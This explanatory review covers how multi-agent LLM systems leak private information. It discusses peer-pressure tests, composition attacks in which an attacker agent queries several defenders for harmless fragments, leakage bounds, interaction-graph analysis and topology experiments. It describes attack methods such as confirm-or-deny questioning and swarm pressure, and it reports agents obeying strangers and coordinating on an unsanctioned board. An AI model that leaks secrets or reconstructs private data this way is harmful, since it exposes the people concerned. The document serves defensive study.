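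The size of that difference is uncertain, partly because the news reports do not give a leak rate for each model. *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, an article from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so results are incomplete for two of the nine models. Price, open weights and safety training also vary together in this group, so the trials cannot show which matters. Even the perfect score has a margin of error, because a model that complied 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of refusing 50 times in a row.

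Check Point's experiment supports the second explanation. With the same model, rule and task, changing only the teammates' behaviour raised violations from 44% to 98%. *Agents of Chaos* offers little help in choosing between the explanations because its agents on Kimi K2.5 shared one Discord server and those on Claude Opus 4.6 shared another, so any difference between the models could be a difference between the groups. The unofficial summary lists agents on both models among those that obeyed strangers, which suggests neither model was immune.

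Both explanations can be true at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that the swarm in the Hugging Face incident worsened the failings of individual agents. If so, a network would do a great deal of harm when its agents sometimes give in, but little when they reliably refuse.

An attacker's freedom to choose a target has this effect. Suppose that 20 agents each have a 15% chance of agreeing to carry a request, independently of one another. An attacker who tries them in turn will find a willing carrier with probability

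1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 0.96.

If all 20 agents ran on a model that reliably refused, the attacker would probably find none that complied. But on a platform like Microsoft's, where each agent acts for a different person, no single owner can upgrade them all. Someone whose agent runs on the best available model may still have confided in a person whose agent runs on a weaker one.

AE Studio varied the models and Check Point varied the number of teammates, but neither has published a comparison of several models at each level of peer pressure. An experiment that varied both the model and the peer pressure would show how much each contributes to leaks. It would give several models the same secret and have the same request come from one stranger, one colleague or a whole group.

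## Can harmless fragments held by different agents add up to a secret?

An attacker who asks several agents for ordinary facts can sometimes combine the answers to learn a secret that no agent holds. This can happen even when every agent follows its own rules.

Imagine a company with 400 employees, where a manager is curious about the health of one of them, Ana. The manager asks three agents one question each:

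- The staff directory's agent replies that Ana works in the legal department.
- The leave agent replies that Ana had 3 March off.
- The travel agent replies that the legal department's taxi account paid for one trip that day, to 14 Mill Street.

A public map shows a dialysis clinic at that address, so Ana may well have kidney disease. The manager could be wrong, since Ana might have been visiting a friend there. But the department links Ana to the taxi account, the date links her to the trip, and the address suggests the condition.

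A filter that examines messages one at a time cannot catch this leak, because none of the three messages mentions health. It could block every department, date and address, but then the agents could not book a taxi. To detect the leak, it would need a record of what the manager had already learned from the other agents and from the map. *Agents That Know Too Much* calls this kind of leak "composition" and says that controls on individual steps address it less than any other kind.

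### Splitting a secret between agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, wrote 119 scenarios to measure how often such an attack works. In each scenario, every defender agent holds a different table. In one, the first table matches customer numbers to names, the second matches them to purchases, and the third contains insurance claims. John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, so anyone who joins the tables can infer that he is checking himself for one, which no single table shows.

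The attacker was an agent running on Qwen3-32B. It could not see the tables, but it could ask the defenders any question in ordinary language, one defender at a time, and it read each answer before asking the next question. The researchers gave it a correct plan for collecting the facts, so they tested only whether it could carry out an attack. They describe the results as approximating an upper bound on leakage. That is true of the planning, but a stronger model might have carried out the same plan more reliably.

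Other questions tested whether the defenders were still useful. These also required several tables, but their answers were harmless. The first number in each cell of the results table is the percentage of sensitive cases in which the attacker learned nothing about the hidden attribute. The second is the percentage of harmless cases that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
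|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Plus a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Plus the list and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

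Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. When this was the only defence, the attacker recovered at least part of the hidden attribute in 68.9% of cases against Qwen3-32B, 65.9% against Gemini and 29.5% against GPT-5.

Ogundoyin and Ikram write that chain-of-thought prompting blocks only 31 to 39% of these reconstructions. The range comes from the original paper's introduction, where it covers Qwen3-32B and Gemini, but the paper's detailed results support only part of it. Chain of thought alone blocked 31.1% and 34.1% for those two models. Gemini reached 39.1% when it also had the list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions. The range also omits GPT-5, which blocked 70.5% with chain of thought alone.

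Even the low figures may overstate the protection. With Qwen3-32B defenders, 68.9% of harmless cases succeeded and 68.9% of sensitive ones at least partly succeeded. With Gemini defenders, both rates were 65.9%. These defenders apparently did not distinguish harmless questions from sensitive ones. Many of the "blocked" attacks may have failed for the same reasons as the harmless requests, such as a mistaken lookup.

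### Defences that consider the questioner

The last three defences in the table did much better. With theory of mind, each defender estimates what the questioner already knows and what another answer would let it infer. With self-voting, one defender reaches several verdicts and refuses if any verdict is to refuse. With consensus, the defenders pool their records of questions and answers, and a single vote against answering blocks the reply.

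Patil and colleagues favour consensus, which they say best balances blocking attacks with answering harmless questions, but the evidence is mixed. On the average of the two scores, consensus was ahead of self-voting for Gemini and GPT-5 but slightly behind for Qwen3-32B. For GPT-5, the defence using the list and past questions scored 78.0, compared with 77.2 for consensus. One percentage point is about one scenario, so differences this small are not enough to rank the defences.

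A more serious limitation is that every defence except plain chain of thought relies on a list of sensitive combinations that somebody wrote in advance. Ana's employer would probably not have thought to list the combination of a department, a leave date and a taxi address. Consensus has another weakness: the defenders show one another their previous answers, so each may receive all the fragments it needs to work out the secret itself.

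### Measuring a leak in bits

Information theory can measure leaks too small to reveal a secret by themselves. It expresses uncertainty about a secret *S* as its entropy, *H*(*S*), in bits. A yes-or-no secret with equal chances has an entropy of 1 bit, and a secret that could be any of 400 equally likely employees has log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits. The mutual information between *S* and an output *O* is the average amount by which seeing *O* reduces the uncertainty:

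I(*S*; *O*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *O*).

It is zero if the output reveals nothing about the secret, and equals *H*(*S*) if the output reveals it completely.

Someone may know that one of 400 employees visited the clinic, but not which one. Learning that the visitor works in the legal department, which has 12 members, removes log₂(400/12) ≈ 5.1 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the visitor was one of the 20 employees who had that day off removes log₂(400/20) ≈ 4.3 bits. Either clue alone leaves at least 12 candidates. If leave is unrelated to department, the two clues add up to about 9.4 bits, which will often be enough to identify the visitor.

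Fragments that individually reveal nothing about a secret can reveal it completely when combined. In an artificial example, a patient's test is equally likely to be positive or negative. One agent announces the result of a fair coin toss, and another announces only whether the coin matches the test, with heads standing for positive. Each message alone has zero mutual information with the test result, but anyone who hears both can work out the result. A filter that checked each message separately would let both through, even if it measured perfectly how much each one revealed about the test.

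### Do leaks add up or double?

In a pipeline, each agent passes its output to the next. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how much the final output can reveal when every agent keeps its own leak small. Agent *i* holds a secret *S*ᵢ and produces an output *O*ᵢ from that secret, some public information and the previous agent's output. Its leak, I(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ), is at most εᵢ. For *n* agents, they prove that

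I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ.

With five agents limited to 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits, and the first agent accounts for more than half of it. The proof requires that:

- the agents form a single line
- their secrets are statistically independent
- each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the output it receives
- the adversary sees only the final output

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri interpret the theorem as showing that early leaks grow exponentially along the line. But an upper bound does not show that leakage ever gets that high, and the same assumptions lead to a much lower one. What the final output reveals has two parts. One is information about the last agent's own secret, which is at most εₙ. The other is information about earlier secrets, which cannot exceed what the previous output contained, because the last agent had no other source for it.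 Repeating this argument back to the first agent gives

I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

The five agents can therefore reveal at most 0.5 bits in total. Small leaks still add up, so a long pipeline can leak far more than the limit for any one agent, but the total does not double with each added agent.

The experiments do not support the doubling. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri ran pipelines of two to five small models on medical and financial questions. With LLaMA-7B on the medical questions, the average mutual information rose from 0.49 for two agents to 1.05 for five. This average measures how much each agent's output reveals about its own secret, which the theorem takes as given, while the theorem limits the leak from the final output. The secrets were internal data such as encoded private prompts, not patients' records. A training penalty on these leaks cut the five-agent average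 to 0.14, while correct answers to harmless questions fell from 87% to 81%.

Neither bound covers the attack on Ana, because the manager sees answers from several agents and the facts are related. In such cases, the combined leak can exceed the sum of the individual leaks, as with the two messages about the coin, which each leak zero bits alone. This is more worrying for a company whose agents answer many people's questions than for one that releases only the final output of a pipeline.

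Ogundoyin and Ikram cite a second theoretical study, *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Multi-Agent LLMs* by Biswas, Yu and colleagues (2025). According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, it combines mutual information with two other measures. Bayesian inference gain is how much an observer's guess improves after seeing the outputs. Rényi differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of different outputs. Biswas and colleagues found that leakage increased with network depth and when agents colluded by pooling what they had seen.

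Ogundoyin and Ikram give neither the formula nor its assumptions, so their summary supports only this general pattern. Rényi limits add up over successive outputs only if each output satisfies its limit. Developers usually have to add random noise to meet the limit, and ordinary agents have no such noise built in.

### No reconstruction in 179,098 cases

Ogundoyin and Ikram also used a language-model judge to search the traffic from their 485 scenarios for signs that someone could recover a protected item from material that did not disclose it.

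| What the judge examined | Cases | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels together | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| Two agents' views together | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

The researchers inspected all 550 flagged cases and rejected every one. In 14 of the 22 single-channel cases, the judge had picked out a decoy value. When the judge flagged two channels, both usually contained the same wrong value. Of the 503 flagged pairs of agents, 443 showed no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60, one agent already had the true value word for word.

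This inspection removed false alarms, but it could not catch reconstructions the judge had missed among the 178,548 unflagged cases. In calibration, the judge missed 2 of 32 ordinary leaks, and a conclusion split across two agents' messages is probably harder to recognise than a paraphrase.

The result is also less precise than the number of cases suggests, because all 179,098 come from the same 485 scenarios and overlap heavily. If each scenario counts as one observation, finding none puts the true rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, compared with about 1 in 60,000 if all the cases were independent. The tests combined at most two agents, so they could have missed an attack like the one on Ana, which used three.

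In a related test, a classifier used 33 features of the agents' behaviour to tell which of two values they held, on runs that never disclosed the protected item. Its accuracy was 56.6% after five turns and fell to chance (50%) after twenty. Ogundoyin and Ikram do not count the small effect as a leak, because the run with one of the values always came first.

They also found that when one agent asked another to confirm or deny a specific value, 25.9% of those turns disclosed the protected item, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. So Ana's manager might not need fragments that prove the secret, only enough to make a good guess and ask the right agent to confirm it.

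### How both findings can be true

Patil and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the fragments would combine, and told the attacker which ones to collect. Ogundoyin and Ikram used scenarios that were not designed this way. Their protected items include account numbers, which nobody could deduce from a department and a date. Their observer was also passive, so it could not ask for a missing fragment.

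The two studies therefore concern different parts of the same risk. For an attacker to succeed, usable fragments must exist, the attacker must work out which ones to collect, and the agents must hand them over. The chance of success is

P(fragments exist) × P(attacker finds a plan) × P(plan works).

Patil and colleagues measured only the last factor, which was about 0.3 to 0.7 with chain of thought alone. If one secret in 100 had usable fragments and attackers found the right plan half the time, a factor of 0.7 would give an overall rate of 0.35%. The one-in-100 and one-half figures are invented, because neither study estimates them for real organisations.

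A better estimate would need real records, in which absences, purchases and journeys are connected because they belong to the same person. Researchers could recruit volunteers at a company and choose facts that no agent states, such as a pregnancy or a planned resignation. An attacker with no plan would then question one agent, then two, and so on up to all of them. The main result would be how much more often the attacker inferred the facts from all the agents than from the most revealing one, after allowing for what it could guess from public information.

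The researchers would also need to plant some secrets they knew an attacker could reconstruct, and inspect a sample of apparent failures, to estimate how many successes their judge had missed. The volunteers would have to accept that the experiment might reveal facts they had kept from their employer, so someone outside the company should run it and keep the results.

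## How is an interaction graph analysed for leaks?

Before a system runs, an analyst can work out where a secret could travel by drawing the system's connections as a graph and following the links from whoever holds the secret. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *NetSafe* for studying teams of language-model agents this way. They asked which patterns of links are safest and called this "topological safety", but they studied misinformation, bias and harmful content rather than privacy.

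### The procedure

The analysis has seven steps:

1. List every person, agent, memory, tool and server that can hold or receive information.
2. Draw a directed link from each of them to every other one it can send information to.
3. For each private item, mark who holds it at the start and who may have it.
4. Follow the links to find everyone the item could reach.
5. Remove the authorised recipients from that list.
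6. Find the links whose control would keep the item from most of the parties that remain.
7. Compare the drawing with recorded traffic and correct it.

In symbols, the graph is *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of parties and *E* is the set of directed links. (The italic *G* is the graph, not the household's guest.) For an item *x*, *A*(*x*) is the set of parties that may have it. Reach(*x*) contains the parties that hold *x* at the start and everyone to whom a chain of links leads from them. The exposure set is

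Reach(*x*) − *A*(*x*),

which contains every party that could receive the item without permission.

To find Reach(*x*), a program starts with the first holders, adds every node they link to, and repeats this until it finds no new nodes. This takes very little time even for thousands of agents. The first three steps are much harder because someone must know the whole system and decide who may have which information.

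### Drawing the links

Memories and tools need their own points in the graph. If R records O's medication on the household notes page and H reads that page, the information travels from R to the notes to H, even if R and H never exchange a message about it. A graph of only agents and their messages would leave out this route.

Permissions can also depend on the channel. Ogundoyin and Ikram consider the item, the recipient and the channel together when deciding whether a disclosure is allowed. An analyst can represent this by drawing a separate link for each channel, such as one from R to M for voice commands and another for diagnostic logs.

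A program can draw the graph for some software. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads an agent system's source code and finds its agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and approval rules. It then adds links for messages, tool inputs and results, and memory reads and writes. The tool recognises 143 ways of expressing such links in five groups of orchestration frameworks. In a sample of 60 programs, it found 1,222 links that could carry data, while two existing tools recorded none.

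Wang and colleagues then used the graphs to search 5,399 real programs for places where text in a prompt could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool. They found them in 238 programs (4.4%), and the most common risk was a tool that sends information outside the system. These are possible routes in the code, not observed leaks.

The tool needs source code, so it can't map a product whose code is secret. It could map a household assistant that a hobbyist had written, but not the manufacturer's server. To find links to a server like that, an analyst has to watch the network traffic, as Mayoral-Vilches did with the Unitree G1.

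### The household worked through

The household's links run both ways, but only six matter for a medication schedule that starts at R: those from R to O, G, M and H, from H to C, and from C to D. The others lead back towards R, to parties the schedule has already passed through.

One step from R adds O, G, M and H. A second step adds C, and a third adds D, so Reach(*x*) contains all seven parties. Since O, R and H are allowed to have the schedule, the exposure set is {G, M, C, D}.

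Filtering the schedule out of everything H sends to C would keep the schedule from both C and D, leaving only G and M in the exposure set. Blocking the link from R to H would have the same effect, but H needs the schedule to order refills. Filtering or blocking any other link would remove at most one unauthorised party.

To keep the schedule from G and M as well, R needs controls on its links to both. A set of links whose removal leaves no route between two parties, or two groups of parties, is called a cut, and the smallest such set is the minimum cut. Here the minimum cut has three links. It can't be smaller, because there are three routes from R to unauthorised parties (one to G, one to M, and one through H to C), no two of which share a link, and each needs at least one control.

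Wu and colleagues call such a boundary the item's frontier. It consists of the links where the item would leave the region in which it may travel. To exclude every unauthorised party without cutting off an authorised one, an analyst has to control every link in the frontier. The minimum cut is more useful in a large system when the analyst is mainly worried about one recipient. For example, controlling either the link from H to C or the link from C to D is enough to keep the schedule from D.

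Controlling the frontier can also block a legitimate delivery. If D were a pharmacy's agent allowed to have the schedule, the filter between H and C would stop the schedule from reaching it. H would then need a direct link to D.

### Distance and shared memory

Reachability treats D, which is three links from R, the same as G, which is one link away. Suppose that each link passes the schedule on half the time, independently of the others. G and M then each receive it with probability 0.5, C with probability 0.5² = 0.25, and D with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. On average, 1.375 of the four reachable unauthorised parties receive the schedule.

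These probabilities can change which link an analyst should control first. The filter between H and C lowers the average by 0.375, but one between R and G lowers it by 0.5. However, R is supposed to give H the schedule, and if it always does, C's probability rises to 0.5 and D's to 0.25. The filter between H and C then lowers the average by 0.75 and is the best choice again. An analyst who gives every link the same probability therefore tends to underestimate leaks that begin with an authorised transfer.

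Distance protects the schedule from D only if the schedule has to pass through H and C. If R, H, C and D share one memory, R can write the schedule there and D can read it without going through H or C. Every reader is then two links from R. If R writes the schedule half the time and D reads it half the time, the probability that D gets it through the memory alone is 0.25, twice as high as before. The filter between H and C would no longer keep the schedule from either C or D, so the owner would need to control what those two agents can read.

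### Measuring the shape of a network

If a group of agents has two-way links and no agent is cut off, an item that starts anywhere can reach everyone. This is true of both a chain and a fully connected group, so Reach(*x*) can't distinguish between them. The table gives four measures that can, for a graph with *n* parties and *m* directed links. The household has *n* = 7 and *m* = 12, counting both directions of each link.

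| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | The number of links on a route | *d*(*u*, *v*) for the shortest route from *u* to *v* | *d*(R, D) = 3 |
| Density | The share of possible links that exist | *m* / (*n*(*n* − 1)) | 12/42 ≈ 0.29 |
| Betweenness | The share of shortest routes between other parties that pass through *v* | *b*(*v*) = Σ [σ(*s*, *t*; *v*) / σ(*s*, *t*)] / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) | R 0.80, H 0.53, C 0.33, others 0 |
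| Minimum cut | The fewest links whose removal leaves no route from *s* to *t* | The smallest *F* ⊆ *E* such that (*V*, *E* − *F*) has no route from *s* to *t* | R to D: 1 link |

In the formula for betweenness, σ(*s*, *t*) is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, and σ(*s*, *t*; *v*) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The sum covers all pairs of parties other than *v*.

R has the highest betweenness, so it is a good place to record traffic. But betweenness gives every pair of parties equal weight, including pairs that would never exchange the schedule. The analyst still needs a particular item's exposure set to decide which links to control for that item.

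### Do these measures predict anything?

A graph measure helps an auditor only if it is related to what agents do. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures in a simulation without language models. Five agents shared a task of 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. Whenever one agent needed another's result, the data took the shortest route, and each agent along that route counted as holding sensitive information from then on.

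Across nine network topologies, denser networks had a smaller share of tool calls involving sensitive information (rank correlation −0.96). Networks with longer average distances between agents had a larger share (0.87).

This result differs from the household example, where each additional link is another way for information to leak, because the simulated agents send only what the task requires. For such agents, a direct link means that no agent in between has to see the data, so a dense network may be safer. Real agents that misroute information could also misuse the direct links, so a dense network may be more dangerous with them.

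Dense networks are also harder to monitor. A fully connected group of 5 agents has 10 two-way links, and a group of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network as a compromise, and calculate that one type would need 70% fewer links on average than a fully connected group. The network of this type that they tested happened to have only 30% fewer, so its good result is weak evidence for networks as sparse as the ones they recommend.

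The published version of *NetSafe*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), compares graph measures with the behaviour of language models. Six agents answered questions together while one spread false answers. The researchers ranked five topologies by the other agents' accuracy after ten turns, then checked whether three graph measures put the topologies in the same order. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

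| Measure | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly information can cross the network | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| How central the attacker is | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.10 | −0.57 |
| Share of shortest routes that pass through the attacker | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Yu and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that graph measures struggle to reflect real safety and that only extensive experiments can evaluate it. They treat the negative scores for centrality as a failure, but a more central attacker should make the other agents less accurate, so a score of −0.90 is close to a perfect prediction. They appear to have reversed the sign for the third measure, which they invented, but not for centrality. Their accuracy figures for the factual questions give a score of −0.70 for the third measure, not 0.70.

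Centrality did not predict the mathematics results, but accuracy there varied by less than three percentage points across topologies, so there was little variation to predict. Five topologies are still too few to establish that any measure works. A false answer may also spread differently from a secret, since agents have no reason to withhold an answer they believe.

### Possible and realised flow

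Liu and colleagues used interaction graphs to measure how topology affects leaks. Such a graph shows possible flow, meaning what the connections permit. A trace, the record of what happened during a run, shows realised flow.

Reachability overstates the risk when agents withhold information. If H asks C only for a free slot in the morning, the schedule never reaches C or D, but both remain in the exposure set. Wang and colleagues accept this kind of error on purpose, because a program's code does not determine whether a language model will use a tool or hand a task to another agent. Their analysis therefore includes every transfer the code allows. The exposure set lists places to check, and its size is not an estimate of how many leaks will occur.

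The graph can also understate the risk, for three reasons. First, M and D belong to companies with their own networks, which the household's graph does not include. Second, tracing one item does not reveal secrets that someone could infer from several others. Third, agents may create channels that nobody planned. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, which a graph of the intended links would have left out.

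Recorded traffic helps with the third problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, lists the events that structured logs record, including tool calls and their results, memory reads and writes, and messages between agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a graph that grows as such events occur. In its example, a user asks an agent to read a new text message, which adds a link to the graph. When that agent contacts a second agent that manages the phone's settings, the graph gains another point and link.

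That system erases the graph and the agents' memories at the end of each round. If the agents kept their memories, an item from one round could leak in the next with no record of where it came from.

An analyst also has to consider when each transfer took place. Suppose C books a courier at nine and H sends C the schedule at ten. The trace links H to C and C to D, but the booking can't include a schedule that C had not yet received. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) rules out false paths like the one from H through C to D by giving every action its own point in the graph and allowing links to run only forward in time.

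Two events may be unrelated even if they occur in the right order. If C receives the schedule and a minute later tells D to avoid eight o'clock, C may have used the schedule, or it may have read the same information in O's calendar. *ExecWeave* (2026) warns that people naturally read a line in such a graph as evidence of a cause, and marks links that its software has only inferred. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs dependencies between events from ordinary logs, but acknowledges that researchers have no benchmark for checking whether such reconstructions are correct. Labels that travel with the data can remove some of this uncertainty. Testers can also run the task twice with different dose times, as Ogundoyin and Ikram did with their protected values, and see whether C's message to D changes.

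If the trace contains a link that is missing from the drawing, the drawing is incomplete, and the analyst should add the link and recalculate every exposure set. A link that appears only in the drawing may not have been used yet. If the schedule never passed from C to D in 300 independent tasks, the analyst can be 95% confident that the schedule takes that route in fewer than about 1% of similar tasks, but cannot conclude that it never will.

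### Systems that add links while they run

Some systems change their own graph during use. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, gives several examples: GPTSwarm adjusts the links between agents to suit the task, DyLAN activates or removes agents according to how much they contribute, and MaAS recruits more agents for harder questions. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, warn that structures created this way bypass any analysis done beforehand. Wu and colleagues' method has this limitation because it assumes that the graph stays fixed throughout a task.

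Adding one link can let agents bypass an existing control. *MANTA* (2026) describes a system that repairs its own structure when a task goes badly. In one case, the system had three agents arranged as a star, and it added the only missing link, between the worker and the agent that checked its results. These two could already reach each other through the hub, so Reach(*x*) stayed the same for every item. But a filter at the hub would have screened everything they exchanged before the change, and would miss anything they sent over the new link.

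The same thing could happen in the household. Suppose the owner has installed the filter between H and C, and the delivery company's agent then opens a direct link to R to arrange when to unlock the door. R can now send the schedule to D, and D can pass it to C. The exposure set grows from two parties back to four, and the filter no longer keeps the schedule from anyone. The minimum cut for all four unauthorised parties rises from three links to four.

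An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation, with existing controls included, whenever a link or an agent is added. A new link from *u* to *v* enlarges Reach(*x*) only if the item could already reach *u* and could not reach *v*, so a program can check most changes almost instantly, provided the system reports each change before the agents start to use it.

Permissions also need to change when a system revises its agents' roles and links. *Topological Coherence for Self-evolving Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that nothing in the revision process ensures that the system's handoffs and memory permissions change to match. For instance, if H recruited a new agent to check its refill orders, that agent might inherit access to all of H's memory, including the schedule, without O knowing that the agent existed. A safer default would be to leave every new agent out of *A*(*x*) until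 O, or a rule that O has approved, adds it.

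## How much does the shape of the network change what leaks?

Two systems can have the same exposure set and still leak at very different rates, because the set shows only where an item could go. Two studies measured how leak rates vary with the shape of the network. Liu and colleagues placed an attacker among the agents, while Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested agents that nobody was attacking. Their results appear to conflict. Tree-shaped groups were among the safest in Liu and colleagues' study, but leaked the most in Ogundoyin and Ikram's main experiment without an attacker.

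### Ten rounds with an attacker

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, one agent, the target, held a document with private details, such as an adoption certificate with the child's name, date of birth and identification number. Every agent received the same general question, which it could answer without the private details. For the adoption certificate, the question was what the number on such a certificate is for. The researchers told the target to use its private knowledge when relevant but to be cautious about sensitive information. They told the attacker to help, ask questions and collect every type of information the task mentioned. The other agents only had to cooperate.

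The agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds. In each round, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages, its own last message and a short note it had written to itself, then wrote a new message. So a detail could travel only one link per round. At the end, the researchers counted the private details in the attacker's final message, and a language model judged whether a reader could infer any others from it. A detail that the attacker read but did not repeat counted as safe, so the rates may understate what the attacker learned.

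The 25 documents contained 104 private details. The table shows the percentage that leaked, averaged over different positions of the attacker and target. Each cell gives the rates for four, five and six agents.

| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 29.65 / 29.01 / 25.32 | 16.51 / 16.99 / 18.70 | 4.65 / 3.68 / 4.49 | 5.29 / 4.65 / 4.27 |
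| Star with outer ring | 25.75 / 20.67 / 23.64 | 14.32 / 16.11 / 14.98 | 5.13 / 2.88 / 2.64 | 5.23 / 4.33 / 3.20 |
| Star | 24.25 / 22.54 / 23.18 | 14.42 / 14.85 / 16.35 | 2.46 / 2.78 / 2.24 | 6.31 / 6.62 / 4.06 |
| Ring | 24.36 / 18.11 / 16.99 | 15.39 / 11.86 / 12.82 | 3.85 / 2.40 / 3.31 | 7.69 / 4.65 / 3.74 |
| Chain | 19.18 / 15.95 / 12.95 | 11.91 / 13.30 / 11.45 | 3.15 / 3.15 / 2.22 | 4.75 / 5.26 / 4.08 |
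| Tree | 17.47 / 6.84 / 15.14 | 15.23 / 11.65 / 12.42 | 3.04 / 1.17 / 2.36 | 6.57 / 3.95 / 5.25 |

The fully connected group leaked most at all three sizes with Llama and DeepSeek, at two with GPT-4o, and at none with GPT-4o-mini. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues concluded from the Llama and DeepSeek results that the ranking of topologies stayed the same when the model changed. In the version published in July 2026, they add the GPT models to the analysis and claim only that broad trends persist. Most of GPT-4o's rates represent two to five leaked details out of 104, so a difference of one or two details could change its ranking of topologies.

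The fully connected results also indicate how noisy the measurements are, because the researchers tested several positions in a group where every position is equivalent. With six agents on DeepSeek, three positions had leak rates of 14.74%, 18.59% and 22.76%. This 8-point spread is larger than the 7-point gap between the highest and lowest topology averages for the same model and group size. Averaging over several positions reduces the noise, but DeepSeek's ranking of topologies remains uncertain. Llama's results are firmer because its equivalent positions differed by about 5 points, while the fully connected group leaked 12 points more than the chain.

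Leakage also depended on the type of information. With Llama, dates and times leaked most, followed by locations. Names rarely leaked, and regulated numbers such as social security and card numbers hardly ever did.

### Distance from the target

The next table groups the results for the chain of six by the number of links between the attacker and the target. Each figure is the average percentage of details leaked across all positions tested at that distance.

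| Links apart | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With Llama, each additional link cut the rate roughly in half. With DeepSeek, the second link made almost no difference, but the rate had more than halved by the fifth. Distant attackers had enough time, since a detail can cross five links in ten rounds. The rate probably fell because the agents in between left details out when they wrote their own messages.

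With Llama, distance from the target also explains most of the difference between topologies. In groups of six, an attacker next to the target obtained between 22% and 31% of the details in every topology. The average was 25.0% for neighbours in the chain and 25.3% in the fully connected group, where everyone is a neighbour. Extra links therefore seem to increase leakage by bringing the attacker closer to the target, and there is little sign that a dense network makes the target reveal more to a neighbour.

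The published averages hide some of this because they give each distinct position equal weight, however many pairs of agents share it. In a star of six, 20 of the 30 pairings of target and attacker involve two outer agents, but these pairings make up only a third of the published average. The table below recalculates Llama's rates assuming every pairing is equally likely. It omits the tree because the researchers tested only a random sample of its positions.

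| Topology, six agents | Average links apart | Published rate (%) | Rate over all pairings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.00 | 25.32 | 25.32 |
| Star with outer ring | 1.33 | 23.64 | 22.43 |
| Star | 1.67 | 23.18 | 18.00 |
| Ring | 1.80 | 16.99 | 19.17 |
| Chain | 2.33 | 12.95 | 12.95 |

The recalculated rates follow average distance closely. The star now falls slightly below the ring, but the two are too close to rank.

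Sampling may also make the tree look safer than it is. Llama's rate for the tree fell from 17.47% with four agents to 6.84% with five, then rose to 15.14% with six. If the researchers numbered the tree's agents from the root down, as is usual, none of the six positions they tested with five agents put the attacker next to the target. The 6.84% is Llama's lowest rate for any topology, but it is weak evidence that trees are safe.

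Liu and colleagues also conclude that a more central target leaks more. The Llama results offer some support, since in chains of all three sizes Llama leaked 6 to 8 points more when the attacker was at the end and the target was next to the attacker than when the two swapped places. DeepSeek showed the opposite with four agents, so the effect of centrality is less certain than that of distance.

### Do larger groups leak less?

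Llama's leakage rate in the ring network fell from 24.36% with four agents to 16.99% with six. Liu and colleagues report that leakage falls slightly as groups grow, and suggest that agents in larger groups check one another more.

The ring's results have a simpler explanation, which is that a larger ring has positions farther from the target, where the attacker obtains less. With four agents, the attacker obtained 30.13% of the details when it was next to the target and 18.59% when it was opposite, an average of 24.36%. With six agents, the rate was almost the same for neighbours, at 29.49%, and was 15.38% two links away. But the six-agent ring also has a position three links away, where the rate was only 6.09%, and this brings down the average.

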